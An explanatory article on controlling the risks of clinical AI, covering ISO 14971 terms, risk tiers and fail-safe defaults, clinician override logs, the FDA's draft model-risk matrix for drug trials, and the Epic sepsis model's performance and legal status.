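# Risk tiers, fail-safe defaults and override logs in clinical AI

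## The four controls and the terms they use

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and whose outputs clinicians use to care for patients. It may flag an X-ray, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, suggest a dose or draft a consultation note. An error in any of these outputs can change a diagnosis, a treatment or a decision to send a patient home. Developers, hospitals and regulators use four controls to limit the harm: they sort uses into risk tiers, choose fail-safe defaults, keep override logs and record the residual risk.

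A risk tier is a class that a regulator, a manufacturer or sometimes a hospital committee assigns to a use or an output according to the harm an error could do. A fail-safe default is the action a system takes automatically when it fails, lacks data or is unsure. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output or proceeds despite its warning. The override log records what the system proposed, what the human did, when, and the stated reason. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

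The controls depend on one another. The tier comes first because it sets how cautious the default must be and how closely a person must check the outputs. Software that sorts appointment letters can stop when it breaks down, but software that adjusts an infusion needs a default that keeps the patient safe until a nurse arrives and a reliable way to call the nurse (escalation, the transfer of a case from the system to a clinician). Human review then lowers the risk by an amount that the designers can only estimate before launch. They can later check that estimate against the log. If reviewers catch fewer errors than the designers assumed, they underestimated the residual risk, and the default or the tier may have to change.

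Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, propose a scale on which the tier determines the depth of review. Their tiers run from R0, for administrative work, through R1 (information for patients) and R2 (support for clinical decisions) to R3, for direct intervention or time-critical action. They set these against four degrees of autonomy:

- Software that only makes suggestions needs a human who keeps responsibility for the decision, and a log of its outputs.
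- Software that writes drafts needs a human in the loop, a person who must approve each draft before it takes effect.
- Software that carries out actions needs narrow permissions, and explicit human authorisation for the high-risk steps.
- Software that completes whole tasks unapproved needs continuous monitoring and an immediate stop.

The scale is a recommendation based on little clinical experience. Of the 223 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies with real patients.

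### The vocabulary of ISO 14971

Most risk terms in this field come from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, quotes the standard's definition of severity as a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

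The probability has two parts, and it helps to keep them apart. van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, writes the probability of harm as

P = P1 × P2

where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 the probability that the situation, once it has occurred, leads to harm. Manufacturers may estimate P directly if they prefer; the split is optional. For software it is convenient, because P1 depends mostly on the error rate and the workflow around it, while P2 depends mostly on the disease and on how soon somebody notices.

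The word "hazard" fits software a little awkwardly. A live wire hurts whoever touches it, but the Johner Institute points out that incorrect information doesn't harm anyone directly. The harm comes through a chain of events, such as when a doctor believes the information and withholds a treatment, and the patient gets worse. Under one working definition, which the institute considers consistent with the standard, a hazard is any external behaviour or failure of a device that contributes to harm. A missed finding and a wrong dose in a note are both hazards under this definition.

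ISO requires manufacturers to define criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level, so two firms can reach different answers about the same device. Many manufacturers plot severity against probability in a grid, but van Vroonhoven warns that the grid alone is not enough to serve as the criteria. Manufacturers must reduce any risk that is too high, and van Vroonhoven ranks the ways to do it. The best is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot arise. Protective measures, such as barriers and alarms, come next. Warnings, instructions and training come last, for when those measures do not reduce the risk enough.

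The manufacturer then estimates the residual risk and judges it by the same criteria. If the risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. The manufacturer records all of this in a file that traces each hazard to its controls (the English health service uses a hazard log for this).

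### One detector, two uses

In this hypothetical example, a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, and 200 of them show a collapsed lung (air between the lung and the chest wall). The hospital installs software to detect the condition. It flags 180 of the 200 and misses the other 10%, or 20 patients a year.

The missed finding is the hazard. What follows from it depends on the context of use: which question the software helps to answer, for which patients, in whose hands and alongside what other evidence. (Device law has the related term "intended use".)

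Suppose the hospital uses the software to move flagged images to the front of the reading queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. The 20 missed patients wait among the unflagged images, so their hazardous situation is delay. P1 is 20 in 10,000, or 0.002. If one in twenty of these delays causes harm, P2 is 0.05, P is 0.0001, and the hospital should expect one harmed patient a year. The hospital can weigh that against the 180 patients whose images a radiologist reads sooner.

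Now suppose the hospital uses the same software to rule out collapsed lungs. Unflagged images get an automatic report of "no collapsed lung", and no radiologist reads them. P1 is still 0.002, but the hazardous situation is now an untreated collapsed lung that nobody is looking for. Doctors will still find some of these cases when patients get worse and have another X-ray, so P2 is less than 1. If P2 is 0.5, P is 0.001 and ten patients a year are harmed. The harm is also likely to be more severe, because leaving a lung collapsed for days is worse than reading the X-ray an hour late.

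The collapsed-lung detector has the same error rate in both uses, but model influence, the weight of the output relative to other evidence, differs. It is modest when a radiologist reads every image and close to total when nobody does. A tier therefore has to be assigned to each use of the detector rather than to the detector itself.

The default for images the software cannot analyse changes as well. If an image is too blurred, the queue-ordering system can leave it where it was, and a radiologist will still read it. In the rule-out system, somebody has to decide in advance what happens to such an image, and the only safe choice is to escalate it to a radiologist. American device law builds the more cautious arrangement into its definition of triage software, which "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and leaves the standard of care as the default for every case (section 892.2080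 in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations). Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a product for collapsed lungs, goes further and flags images for priority without changing their order, according to the product summary on the website of the consultancy Innolitics.

When queue ordering moves one patient forward, it moves others back. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated this effect at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices. In their simplest case, one radiologist reads brain scans in a moderately busy clinic, and software flags strokes caused by a blocked large artery. No software looks for bleeds under the skull. When the software was set to save the stroke patients the most time, at a false-alarm rate of about 20%, patients with bleeds waited up to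 about 15 minutes longer on average. Looser settings put more false alarms ahead of them, and their delay grew to around 50 minutes. Stroke patients whom the software misses go into the same low-priority class as the patients with bleeds.

These figures come from a model, and *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) found that the time saved in practice varied with how the radiologists worked. Still, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control introduces new risks, and the longer wait for everyone without a flag is clearly such a risk.

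Rule-out has also been studied on real X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, in which Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues estimated how many unremarkable chest X-rays software could report with no human in the loop. Plesner told the RSNA that software could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays this way, with fewer clinically relevant errors than under current practice. He added that a hospital should try the method prospectively before anyone recommends it widely. At least one firm already has a product for this. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation of ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, on 82,761 reports. If the Danish estimate holds up, rule-out could be safer than the tired human readers it relieves, and we would need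 to compare the ten harmed patients in the invented example with the number that radiologists miss on their own. The example omits that comparison because it assumes that a radiologist who reads an image always sees the collapsed lung.

### What a human check is worth

The hospital could keep the rule-out system and add a person to review the images it rules out. If this person catches 80% of the misses, 16 of the 20 missed patients get their diagnosis and four do not. P1 falls to 0.0004 and, with P2 still at 0.5, the expected harm falls from ten patients a year to two.

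| Use of the detector | Share of misses the check catches | Missed patients nobody finds on the X-ray | Expected patients harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue ordering | Radiologist reads all images | 0 (20 found late) | 1 |
| Rule-out, no check | 0% | 20 | 10 |
| Rule-out with check | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Rule-out with check | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| Rule-out with check | 95% | 1 | 0.5 |

The residual risk is proportional to the share of misses that the check lets through. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 95% cuts the risk to a tenth, with no change to the software. But if the manufacturer improves the detector so that it misses 5% instead of 10%, the reviewers may notice that it is rarely wrong, relax, and catch 60% of the misses instead of 80%. Ten misses times 40% leaves four patients, the same as before. This relaxing is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when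 other evidence shows it to be wrong.

Reaching 80% may be difficult. If the software also raises false alarms on 5% of the healthy images, it rules out 9,330 images a year, of which about one in 470 shows a collapsed lung. Checking them all carefully would use up most of the time rule-out was supposed to save, so the hospital will be tempted to settle for a quick look. The images the software misses are probably also the harder ones, showing small collapses that a human might overlook too. A reviewer who finds 80% of all collapsed lungs may therefore find a much smaller share of those the software missed. The calculation should use only the second figure, which has to come from experiments with clinicians or from the hospital's own records.

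### Two kinds of override

The word "override" covers two different acts. One is rejecting the system's advice. For example, a reviewer opens an image that the software has ruled out, sees a collapsed lung and reports it. The system does not block this, and the reviewer's judgement protects the patient. The other is bypassing a safety block. Suppose the hospital's system blocks automatic reports for patients who have just had chest surgery, and a doctor in a hurry enters a reason and releases one anyway. This override removes the protection that the block provided. A block that the user cannot bypass, or can bypass only by a separate procedure, is called a hard stop.

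Xu and colleagues assign advice to software that only suggests, and blocks to software that acts through "gates". A single override rate that mixes the two is close to useless. If reviewers often reject advice, the software may be poor or the reviewers may be alert. If staff often pass a block, that suggests the block fires too often or they no longer read it. Rare rejection is the hardest to interpret, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped looking.

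The log also omits errors that nobody caught. If the software misses 20 patients a year and the reviewers catch 80% of them, the log will contain 16 reversals and four patients will go unfound. It will also contain 16 reversals if the software misses 32 patients and the reviewers catch half of them, but then 16 patients will go unfound. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital needs evidence from outside the log, such as a second reading of a random sample of ruled-out images, or a search for patients who came back with a collapsed lung after an automatic report.

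ISO 14971 provides for this correction. Van Vroonhoven stresses that manufacturers must actively collect information about a device in use rather than wait for complaints. If a risk is no longer acceptable, they have to consider new controls, sometimes for devices already on the market. A hospital that had assumed 80% and found 50% would have to raise its estimate from two harmed patients a year to five, and might well go back to reading every image.

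### Where "model risk" comes from

The term "model risk", which also recurs in rules for clinical AI, comes from bank supervision. In guidance of April 2011, the Federal Reserve defined it as "the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". Because this definition includes misuse, a detector that a manufacturer had tested for queue ordering would carry model risk if a hospital used it for rule-out, even if its error rate were exactly as advertised.

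On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance, along with several related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of model risk to adverse financial consequences, but keeps the point that a sound model can be high-risk when misapplied. It advises banks to match their oversight to a model's "materiality", which combines the model's purpose with how much of the bank's business depends on its output. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the ground that they are new and changing fast, and leaves each bank to work out its own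 controls for them.

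## The FDA's model-risk matrix for AI in drug trials

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its core is a version of model risk that comes from engineering rather than banking. The draft covers laboratory and animal studies, trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office work (such as drafting a submission) that does not affect patients or the reliability of a study.

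The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and had not made it final by mid-2026, more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, 2026, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, counted more than 100 comments. PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, asked the FDA to define the word "model" and to distinguish models by their degree of autonomy. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year.

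The draft is not binding, and a final version would also consist of recommendations. Companies still have reason to follow it. In *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, Kyle Dolinsky points out that some FDA drafts never become final and that the industry follows them when it has nothing else. According to RAPS, Fakhouri has put the number of submissions with AI components received by the FDA's drug centre since 2016 at more than 800.

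### Seven steps and two examples

The aim of the procedure is to establish a model's credibility, by which the FDA means trust, based on evidence, in how the model performs in one particular context of use. The sponsor (the company responsible for the drug) takes seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
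5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For the next trial, the sponsor proposes a model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants with a low predicted risk would go home after the dose, and staff would monitor them as outpatients.

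Drug B is an injection sold in multidose vials. Its manufacturer wants to use an AI system to detect wrong fill levels from images of every vial. If a vial contains too little, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount or may combine two vials to make one dose, and either could lead to a medication error.

| | Drug A: who can go home | Drug B: fill level of vials |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring? | Do the vials meet the specification for fill volume? |
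| Other evidence | None | Staff measure the volume in a representative sample of each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA's matrix bases model risk on two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer to the question were wrong. The sponsor rates the two separately, and model risk rises as either rating rises. The ratings depend on expert judgement, and the FDA encourages sponsors to discuss them with the agency early.

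The sponsor has to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering the model's role in it. For Drug A, the wrong decision is sending home a patient who needs to be in hospital, and the consequence is the same whether a model or a doctor made that decision. The FDA recommends that sponsors consider both how severe the adverse outcome could be and how probable it is.

Neither axis includes the model's error rate, so an excellent model and a poor one get the same rating if they do the same job with the same supporting evidence. The sponsor assigns the rating in step 3, before testing the model in the later steps, and the rating determines how good the evidence about errors has to be.

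### What independent evidence changes

Suppose 200 people are in the trial of Drug A and ten of them would have the reaction. (The FDA gives no such figures.) The model labels 120 people as low risk, including two of the ten. If no other evidence is used to assess their risk, those two have a life-threatening reaction at home.

Now suppose the sponsor keeps everybody for six hours and takes a blood sample, which shows an early sign of the reaction in three out of four people who will have it, and anyone with the sign stays longer. The expected number of people who go home and have the reaction falls from two to 0.5. The model is as accurate as before, but its influence is lower because a low-risk prediction no longer sends anyone home by itself. The consequence hasn't changed, because anyone the model and the blood test both miss is in as much danger as before. If the influence fell to low,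 the model risk would be medium, as it is for Drug B.

The added evidence is worth this much only if it is independent. A doctor who looks at the same baseline values and can see the model's prediction may simply agree with it. The FDA addresses part of this problem by advising sponsors to test the human and the model as a team, as well as the model alone, when a use involves a human in the loop.

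A sponsor could also make a wrong decision less dangerous, for instance by giving everyone who goes home a wearable monitor and a room next to the hospital. The FDA does not discuss this case, but this might lower the consequence itself under its definitions. In the notation of ISO 14971, the blood test reduces P1, the probability that a person who will react is at home, and the monitor reduces P2, the probability that being at home leads to harm.

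The low influence rating for Drug B is debatable. Suppose staff measure 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If the camera slips and the system passes 1,000 underfilled vials, there is a more than 99% chance that the sample includes at least one. If the system passes 20 underfilled vials scattered through the batch, the chance is about 10%. The sample is therefore good independent evidence about the batch as a whole, but the AI system is close to being the only check on any single vial. A manufacturer that worried mainly about single vials could reasonably rate the influence higher than the FDA does.

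### The plan and the report

In step 4, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan, which is more demanding when the model risk is higher. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter criteria for acceptable performance.

The sponsor first describes the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, and explains why it chose this approach. It then describes the data it used to build the model, including where they came from, who labelled them and whether they represent the patients or the production line in question. After describing the training, the sponsor explains how it will test the finished model on data not used in development, such as data from a different trial. It should give every performance estimate with a confidence interval and state the model's limitations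 and possible biases.

The confidence intervals could be a serious obstacle for Drug A. If the test data included 60 people who had the reaction and the model rated all 60 as high risk, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, by a standard approximation (three divided by the number of cases). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the sponsor would need about 300 people with the reaction and no misses. Few companies would still be developing a drug that had caused 300 life-threatening reactions in trials. A high model-risk rating can therefore require more evidence than the sponsor can get by testing the model alone, which gives the sponsor a strong reason to add something like the blood test.

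After carrying out the plan, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment report that contains the question of interest, the context of use, the risk rating, the plan, the results and every deviation from the plan. Without the record of deviations, a sponsor that sees disappointing results could change the test data or the pass mark and present the new version as the original plan. The sponsor may include the report in a submission or keep it for inspectors to see on request. The FDA advises sponsors to agree with the agency in advance on which to do.

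The report describes a model at one moment, which may be enough for a trial that uses a fixed version. The vial system would run for years, and the glass, the lighting or the software could change in that time. The FDA recommends continuous monitoring for such models, with a plan that lists which measures the manufacturer will watch, how often, and what will trigger a new test. After a large change, the manufacturer may have to repeat parts of the credibility assessment.

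### When a model falls short

In step 7 the sponsor or the FDA may conclude that the evidence is too weak for the level of risk. The draft lists five possible outcomes, which would look roughly like this for Drug A:

- The sponsor adds other evidence, such as the blood test, and so lowers the model's influence.
- It tests the model more rigorously, or develops it further with more data.
- It introduces controls that reduce the risk, such as the wearable monitor.
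- It changes the modelling approach.
- It accepts that the model is inadequate for this use, and either drops the use or revises it.

The sponsor might instead use the model to select the participants whom nurses check most often, while everyone stays for 24 hours as before. A participant whom the model missed would still be in a hospital bed. This would also change the question of interest, so the sponsor would have to rate the consequence again.

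The draft sets no minimum performance standard for models, so the standard depends heavily on each sponsor's discussions with the FDA, and two sponsors with similar models could agree to different ones. This may be unavoidable in a document that covers uses as different as inspecting vials and predicting life-threatening reactions.

### The engineering standard behind the matrix

The FDA acknowledges that the ideas in steps 1 to 3 come from ASME V&V 40, a verification and validation (V&V) standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The standard covers physics-based computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of how a stent bends inside an artery. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with a physical experiment, such as bending real stents on a test bench.

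Engineers wrote the standard because a simulation's validity depends on its use. A rough model may be good enough for choosing between two prototypes but far too rough to replace a fatigue test on a permanent implant. The standard therefore requires the user to state the question and the context of use, rate influence and consequence, and match the rigour of the checks to those ratings. If the manufacturer also tests the stents physically, the simulation has less influence, just as sampling vials reduces the influence of the camera system.

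These first steps transfer well to AI, but the rest transfer less well. The equations for bending metal are known, so an engineer has some grounds for trusting a simulation slightly outside the range of the experiments. A model trained on past patients gives much weaker grounds for such trust, and its performance may drop when new patients differ from them. This is presumably why the FDA took the risk assessment from V&V 40 but filled step 4 with questions about data.

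The draft's risk-based approach also appears in the joint principles for AI in drug development that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued in January 2026. The principles, which also include a clear context of use, are voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

### A score in place of a matrix

Hospitals have to sort many more tools than a drug sponsor does, and a formula may appeal to them because it seems to need less discussion. Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, propose one. An oversight committee would give each tool three scores between 0 and 1. Clinical impact (CI) is the tool's direct effect on decisions about care. Data sensitivity (DS) reflects the type and amount of health information it processes, and operational dependency (OD) is how far critical services rely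 on it. The committee then calculates

R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

and reads off one of five tiers. The last column below is an addition to the proposal. It gives the share of all possible combinations of scores that fall in each tier, if every combination is equally likely.

| Tier | R | Example from Kumar and colleagues | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | below 0.2 | Appointment reminders | 0.4% |
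| 1, low | 0.2 to 0.4 | Medical transcription | 2.9% |
| 2, moderate | 0.4 to 0.6 | AI-assisted radiology screening | 8.0% |
| 3, high | 0.6 to 0.8 | Prediction of deterioration in intensive care | 15.5% |
| 4, critical | 0.8 and above | Surgical robots, sepsis intervention systems | 73.2% |

The transcription software has a limited effect on care, so a committee might score its clinical impact at 0.3. It processes entire consultations, which suggests 0.9 for data sensitivity. If it failed, the clinic could go back to typing with some disruption, so operational dependency might be 0.4. The squares of these scores (0.09, 0.81 and 0.16) add up to 1.06, and R, the square root of that sum, is 1.03. This puts the software in Tier 4 with the surgical robots, although Kumar and colleagues name transcription as an example of Tier 1. Other committees would choose other scores, but they would struggle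 to reach Tier 1. Even if the software handled no sensitive data, the other two scores would give an R of 0.5 and put it in Tier 2.

Kumar and colleagues call the formula "normalized", but as printed it runs from 0 to about 1.73, while the top tier, Tier 4, starts at 0.8. A single score of 0.8 is enough for Tier 4, and so are three scores of 0.5. Dividing R by the square root of three would make it run from 0 to 1 and would move the transcription software down to Tier 2. But it would create a worse problem, because a tool with the maximum clinical impact of 1 and zero on the other two scores would get 0.58 and also land in Tier 2.

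Rescaling cannot fix this, because the formula adds up different kinds of things. A hospital prevents privacy breaches and wrong treatments in different ways, and the committee cannot tell from a high total which of them to work on. The formula also has no separate place for independent evidence. If a doctor starts to check every output, the committee can only account for this by lowering the clinical impact, which mixes influence with consequence. The FDA's matrix rates the two separately, so a sponsor can see that the blood test changes the influence but not the consequence.

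### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Risk matrices like the FDA's have a poor reputation among risk analysts. The best-known criticism is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which addresses the common grid of severity against probability, like the one in the English health service's hazard logs. Cox argued that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

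A risk grid can put very different risks in the same box, and it can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a two-by-two grid scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1 has one high rating, so it ranks as medium. A hazard with 0.4 on both has none, so it ranks as low. Yet the low-ranked hazard is the greater risk, because its probability times severity is 0.16, compared with 0.06 for the other. Such reversals become more common when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, a familiar pattern in medicine. In those conditions, Cox wrote, a matrix can be "worse than useless". He also objected that the ratings are subjective, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

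Some of this applies to the FDA's matrix. "High" consequence covers both a death in a trial and an underfilled vial, although the FDA would surely not regard them as equally bad. The disagreement over the vial system's influence is an example of the subjectivity Cox described. His arithmetic does not carry over directly, because model influence is not a probability. Multiplying influence by consequence would not give the expected harm, because it leaves out the error rate.

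Defenders of the matrix can reply that it was meant to set effort, not to measure risk. The FDA says it rates models to decide how much work should go into establishing their credibility. A coarse scale may be enough for that. The sponsor of Drug A needs to know that its model requires the fullest testing, but not whether the model is three or four times as risky as another company's. If the rating is too high, the sponsor does some unnecessary testing.

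The reply is persuasive for ratings that are too high, but weaker for ratings that are too low. Cox's criticism included using matrices to allocate resources, and testing effort is a resource. A model rated too low gets lighter testing, which is less likely to reveal that the rating was wrong. In the vial example, sampling lowers the system's risk to medium, so the FDA may ask for less evidence. A less demanding test of the system could then miss the same scattered underfilled vials that the sample tends to miss. Early discussion with the FDA offers some protection, because the agency can challenge a rating before the sponsor acts on it.

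The same reply is a weaker defense of the R score. Kumar and colleagues also use their tiers to set effort, with more frequent fairness checks for tools in Tiers 3 and 4 and full causal explanations of outputs for tools in Tier 4. But if most combinations of scores lead to Tier 4, the score hardly distinguishes between tools, and the committee would have to require causal explanations of transcription software's outputs. R also looks more exact than a "high" or "medium" rating, so a committee may be slower to question it.

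In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI, which Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises. The paper again uses two axes, how independently the software acts and how severe the harm would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The centre concedes that the difference between informing a user and directing one may be a matter of degree.

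## A sepsis warning tool under American and European law

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software that reads the electronic health record, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

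How the law classifies a sepsis warning tool largely determines who has to test it, and when. The manufacturer of a medical device usually has to show evidence to an outside body before selling it. If the tool is not a device, it goes untested unless the hospitals that buy it test it themselves.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records of 38,455 hospital stays in the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. They compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with what happened to the patients, and counted a score of 6 or more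 as an alert.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so 18% of all stays had an alert, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Doctors had already given most of the 843 patients antibiotics on time. An alert could have helped most with the other 183, whose antibiotics were late. Staff would have had to look into 38 flagged stays to find one of these patients.

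The researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63.

Epic disputed the study, although the threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

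Another weakness was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order gives the doctor little new information. Dutta and colleagues describe an evaluation in which version 1 had an AUROC of 0.62 over all its predictions, but 0.47 when the researchers counted only those made before treatment began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also cites results for version 1 as high as 0.83.

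In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four American health systems that were using it for live alerts (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta and colleagues ran it at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores.

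| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 38,455 | 227,091 | 198,494 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 82% |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% | 11% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. But the four health systems also ran version 1 in the background, and version 2 outperformed it on every measure at every site. Version 2 still performed fairly well when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first signs that doctors suspected sepsis (AUROC 0.80 to 0.90).

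The share of correct alerts is still low, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan in the newer study, about 41 involved sepsis. At a sensitivity of 60%, version 2 flags 25 of those. It also falsely flags 163 (17%) of the other 959, so 25 of its 188 flags (13%) are correct. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for the same patient, but this does not make them more accurate.

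The published sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on a score from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. In effect, the tool by default gives no usable warning without a blood count, and the hospital has to rely on its staff to notice sepsis.

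Results also varied a lot between hospitals. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A single review on one hospital's data would therefore give a regulator limited information about how the model performs at another. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that an Epic sepsis model did, and it was a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias.

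Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, by August 2025.

### Four criteria in American law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
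2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance that replaced the 2022 version. The guidance is not binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law.

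A sepsis tool may already fail Criterion 1 if its inputs form a pattern. The FDA (2026) defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. This would cover readings from a continuous glucose monitor but generally not the routine vital signs a nurse takes at separate visits. The FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from the record as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration. A sepsis model that relied on such readings would probably fail, while one that used diagnoses and single laboratory results might pass. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two kinds of data.

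### One recommendation instead of a list

Under Criterion 3, the FDA expects software to offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction fails the criterion, because the agency sees this as directing the professional's judgement rather than supporting it. When there was only one sensible option, developers could either add a few poor alternatives to make a list or accept regulation as a device.

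Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy without an act of Congress. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

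The FDA illustrates the limits of this tolerance with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

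The subject is much the same within each pair, but the products on the right leave the professional less time to think.

### What happened to time-critical decisions

In the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, software met Criterion 3 only if it was "not intended to support time-critical decision-making", according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. The FDA's reason was automation bias. It expected people to over-rely on software more when they had no time to consider other information, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*.

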